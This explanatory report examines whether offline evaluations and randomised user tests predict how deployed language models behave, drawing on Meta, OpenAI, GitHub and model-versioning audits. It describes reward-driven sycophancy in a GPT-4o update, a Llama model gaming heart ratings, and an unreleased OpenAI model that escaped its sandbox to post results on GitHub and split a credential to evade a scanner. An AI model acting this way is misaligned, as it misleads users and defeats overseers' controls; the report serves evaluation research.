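Even a small correlation between prompts from the same user can change whether a result is statistically significant. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, randomly assigned users of Meta's assistant to three versions of a Llama model and counted how often they gave a reply a heart. Each version received at least a million prompts. Two versions had been trained on a reward that predicted hearts, one with a moderate weight on that reward and one with a heavy weight. The moderate version got 9.7% more hearts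 than the baseline (p = 0.034), and the heavy version got 28% more. The calculation treated each prompt as independent. If users sent five prompts each with a correlation of 0.05, the variance would be 1.2 times as large and the p-value for the moderate version would rise to 0.053. The heavy version's 28% increase would still be far larger than chance could plausibly explain.

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that nothing changed. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports four rounds of experiments with 14 candidate models and randomly assigned users. In one comparison with the existing system, no quality or engagement measure was significantly worse. But the estimated change in how regularly users came back was −2.50, with a margin of ±4.31, so the data were compatible with anything from a loss of 6.81 to a gain of 1.81. After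 the second round, GitHub's researchers concluded that matching the old model on offline benchmarks and passing the online measures were together not enough to establish that a model was ready.

### How offline scores compare with randomised results

Randomised experiments also provide a cleaner record of how well offline tests predict the effect of a change. The largest is from Meta. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) collected 489 comparisons from 27 experiments on one assistant, covering new checkpoints and new system prompts. The outcome was user engagement over seven days.

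In Li and colleagues' offline test, each candidate model replies to 4,832 fixed conversation prefixes. A classifier trained on past conversations estimates how likely the user would be to return within six hours of each reply. A second step, fitted to earlier experiments, predicts the change in engagement from the difference in scores and other information, such as whether the candidate belongs to a more capable class of model. The researchers froze the procedure and applied it to eight later experiments with 113 comparisons.

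The classifier's score alone gave 72 definite predictions, 31 of which were in the wrong direction. The full procedure gave 75, none of which were in the wrong direction. The experiment found a significant change in the predicted direction for 58 of those 75 and no significant change for the other 17.

All 31 reversals came from comparisons between models of different capability classes. Comparisons within the same class are closer to the choice between two checkpoints. Of the 40 predictions based on the raw score in these comparisons, 23 were right and none was reversed. In the other 17 cases, there was no significant change. The full procedure did only slightly better on these comparisons, and the difference could be due to chance. An offline score can therefore be a reasonable guide to the direction of change between similar models, even when it fails badly for dissimilar ones.

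Meta's test has a better record than OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, but Meta built the test from the behaviour it wanted to predict. Five other offline evaluators that Meta used, a mix of judge models and rule-based checks, did much worse on a shared set of 157 comparisons. The best of the five had an F1 score of 46.7% for predicting significant changes, compared with 72.4% for a calibrated version of the engagement test. Li and colleagues use their test to choose which candidates to try, but still rely on randomised experiments to decide whether to launch them.

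*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), by other Meta researchers, reports an encouraging result from less data. Three successive versions of a chat model that looked better in offline evaluations also raised engagement in small randomised tests, though the margins of error for some of these gains included zero.

None of these experiments measures whether the model behaved well. People may return to an assistant because it solved their problem, because it failed and they have to ask again, or because it tells them what they want to hear.

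### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company's pre-release checks had found.

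The offline evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update in a randomised test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned with its tone and style and did not explicitly flag flattery. No evaluation in the release process measured flattery. OpenAI went with the favourable results over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

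Random assignment isn't enough if the experiment records the wrong outcome. OpenAI judged its user tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The update being tested had added a training reward based on the same kind of thumbs ratings, so the tests partly measured whether the model had become better at earning that reward. Having a judge model score replies from both groups against a fixed definition of flattery would have been a more independent measure.

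The ratings may not have been the only cause. The update combined several changes, including to memory and the use of fresher data, and each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company has not shown how much each change contributed, and its account doesn't include the rate of flattering replies for either version. Those rates would be hard to estimate from a before-and-after comparison, because OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the problem late on 27 April, a day before the rollback started.

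OpenAI has since added evaluations of flattery to its release process. It also committed to blocking a launch based on experts' impressions, even when user tests look good.

### Why approval ratings can reward the fault

Users rate a reply on how it strikes them before they have acted on it. Suppose people ask about a plan to put all their savings into one company. Candid replies get a thumbs-up 40% of the time and flattering ones 60%. If the model writes equal numbers of each during training and each thumbs-up earns a reward of 1, the average reward is 0.5, so flattering replies have an average advantage of +0.1 and candid ones −0.1. Training then makes flattery more common, and the share of thumbs-up rises. A user test based on the same ratings shows an improvement, although it doesn't measure the money users later lose on the plan.

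Han and colleagues observed a milder case. Users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of replies, often to end a conversation on a friendly note, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. After training on predicted hearts, the model said goodbye more often:

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Replies containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
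| None (baseline) | – | 0.72% | – |
| Moderate | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| Heavy | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

Both trained versions ended their replies with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline. In one conversation, the heavily trained version kept saying goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. The model that predicted hearts sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, because people rarely reward a refusal. The heavily trained version would have ranked first in an experiment that counted only hearts.

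Ratings are still somewhat informative, since users who gave hearts to a larger share of replies on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. This doesn't show that raising the share would keep people longer. A fall in approval is as ambiguous as a rise. For example, GPT-5-Mini-R's lower preference score after the IH-Challenge training could mean worse answers or only a less pleasing style. The company should record ratings alongside independent labels and read a sample of replies where the two disagree.

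### Goblins in ChatGPT

A reward can also change replies to users whom the developer never meant it to affect. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit that, like calculator hacking, became visible with GPT-5.1. The model had begun to use goblins, gremlins and other creatures as metaphors. This had not shown up as a drop in evaluation scores. Users' complaints that the model was overfamiliar led to a check, and a safety researcher who had noticed the creatures asked for them to be included. The word "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT after the launch, and "gremlin" 52% more common.

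OpenAI found the main source after the habit grew stronger with GPT-5.4. It was ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which users could select and whose system prompt called for playful language. This personality accounted for 2.5% of replies but 66.7% of "goblin" mentions, making the word about 78 times as frequent per reply there as elsewhere. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, the reward used to train the personality scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem.

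Training applied that reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but as creature words became more common with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI suspects a feedback loop in which some of the model's own answers that mentioned creatures became examples for later training. The training data for GPT-5.5 contained many creature words. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality in ChatGPT, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality.

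The case also shows how easily a before-and-after comparison can mislead. GPT-5.4 began mentioning goblins less often in mid-March 2026 because OpenAI withdrew the personality, while the model stayed the same. Someone who compared its first weeks with its later ones might have concluded that the model had improved.

A stray mention of goblins does little harm, and it is useful as evidence mainly because anyone can count the word. If a habit such as unwarranted confidence spread in the same way, it would be much harder to notice because no single word marks it. To find such habits, the company can compare random samples of replies from both checkpoints without working from a list of known faults. The samples can include replies to customers outside the group the training was meant to serve.

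### Evaluations built from real incidents

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) also reports a case in which better evaluation results did carry over to use. It concerns an unreleased model that could work alone for very long periods. During limited use inside the company, the model did things that the existing tests had not covered. In one task, it was told to post results only to Slack, the company's messaging system. It spent about an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox meant to isolate it, then posted the results publicly on GitHub. In another, it split a login credential into two pieces so that a security scanner would not recognise it.

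OpenAI paused access and turned these failures into new evaluations. It reports that improving on them "led to safer behavior once deployed in production". Readers of benchmark announcements usually have to assume such a link between scores and behaviour in use. The method makes sense because the test items come from the setting where the model will work.

But the account gives almost no numbers to support this claim. It doesn't include failure rates before or after, the number of tasks, or a control group. Before restoring access, OpenAI also trained the model to remember instructions over long tasks, added a monitor that can pause a session, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. Any of these changes could have made the model safer to use, even if the evaluations predicted nothing.

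OpenAI replayed "a small set" of earlier situations with the new safeguards, which caught considerably more misaligned actions. OpenAI judged those they missed to be of low severity. But the replay tests the monitor more than the model. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, objected that the fixes mostly catch the model's attempts and don't remove its tendency to make them. If he is right, the missing figure is the number of misaligned actions the model attempts per task, counted separately from the number that succeed.

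OpenAI adds that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since access resumed. The strength of that evidence depends on how much the model was used. For example, if there were no failures in 1,000 tasks, that would still be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 0.3%.

The Challenging Prompts also come from real failures, but their scores matched the direction of change in production only slightly more often than chance. Evaluations built from recent incidents in one narrow setting may do better, but showing this would require published rates. A convincing test would give some staff the old version of the model and others the new one, use the same monitor for both, and report attempts per 1,000 tasks alongside the change in the evaluation score.

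### Whether the tested model is the one in use

All these comparisons depend on the company knowing which model its customers are using. If the model runs on a provider's servers, the company can identify it only by name.

*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, an audit presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, examined the public documentation of seven model developers and six hosting companies. It looked for the exact version of the model in a published safety evaluation, a version identifier visible to customers using the service, and a clear account of which changes lead to a new evaluation. None of the 13 providers met all three criteria.

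The audit also ran four small probes of live services. One repeated a fixed test over 30 days, with settings meant to make the answers repeatable. The others compared hosts of DeepSeek V3, compared languages within one service, and examined answers that steer a user towards safety without refusing. Behaviour could vary with time, host, language and type of response. The probes illustrate the problem but don't measure how common such variation is. They also can't identify the cause, because an outsider can't tell a new model from a new filter or system prompt.

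Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, give more detail on where the connection breaks, from a separate check of nine developers and seven hosts:

| What a developer provides | Developers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Versioned or dated model identifiers | 9 |
| Quantitative safety results | 7 |
| A list of which version each general name currently refers to | 2 |
| Safety results that name a fixed version available to customers | 1 |
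| A way for outsiders to match a reply to the evaluation of the model that wrote it | 0 |

Anthropic was the only developer to name a fixed version, but some of its figures on dangerous capabilities came from several internal versions. OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5 refers to "gpt-5-thinking" and doesn't connect that name to "gpt-5-2025-08-07", which customers can request. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months. One person scored the developers, though a co-author then checked the evidence behind each score.

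Even the same version of a model can behave differently on different services, because hosts add their own filters and may store the model's weights at lower precision. Microsoft's Azure, for example, applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own service doesn't have. *The name is not the model*, a forum post, describes one model reached through two services. About one in ten refusals through one service cited a numbered refusal rule, while none through the other did, although the logged system prompt contained no such rule.

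These findings show that outsiders can't verify whether providers serve the same models they test, though not that the served models are worse. A benchmark result for a named model therefore describes one version, with particular settings, on the day of the test. The two Olmo checkpoints with the 4.8-point gain on IFEval are published files, so a company that runs them itself knows it has the models that were tested. A similar gain for a model available only through a provider may apply to a version that customers never used, or stopped using months ago. Outsiders who want to check may also face legal limits. Abraham and Bucknall found that the terms of six of the nine developers restrict benchmarking or contain clauses on competing products that could be read as restricting it.

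The company can protect itself by requesting a dated version where one exists, and by recording the version, host, settings and system prompt with every test. *ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies* proposes that researchers attach a small set of fixed probes to their results, for example to check that a model still refuses a certain request or calls a tool in the right format. The company can run such probes every week. If the results shift without an announced change, the earlier comparison between checkpoints may no longer hold, and the company should repeat it on the service its customers use.
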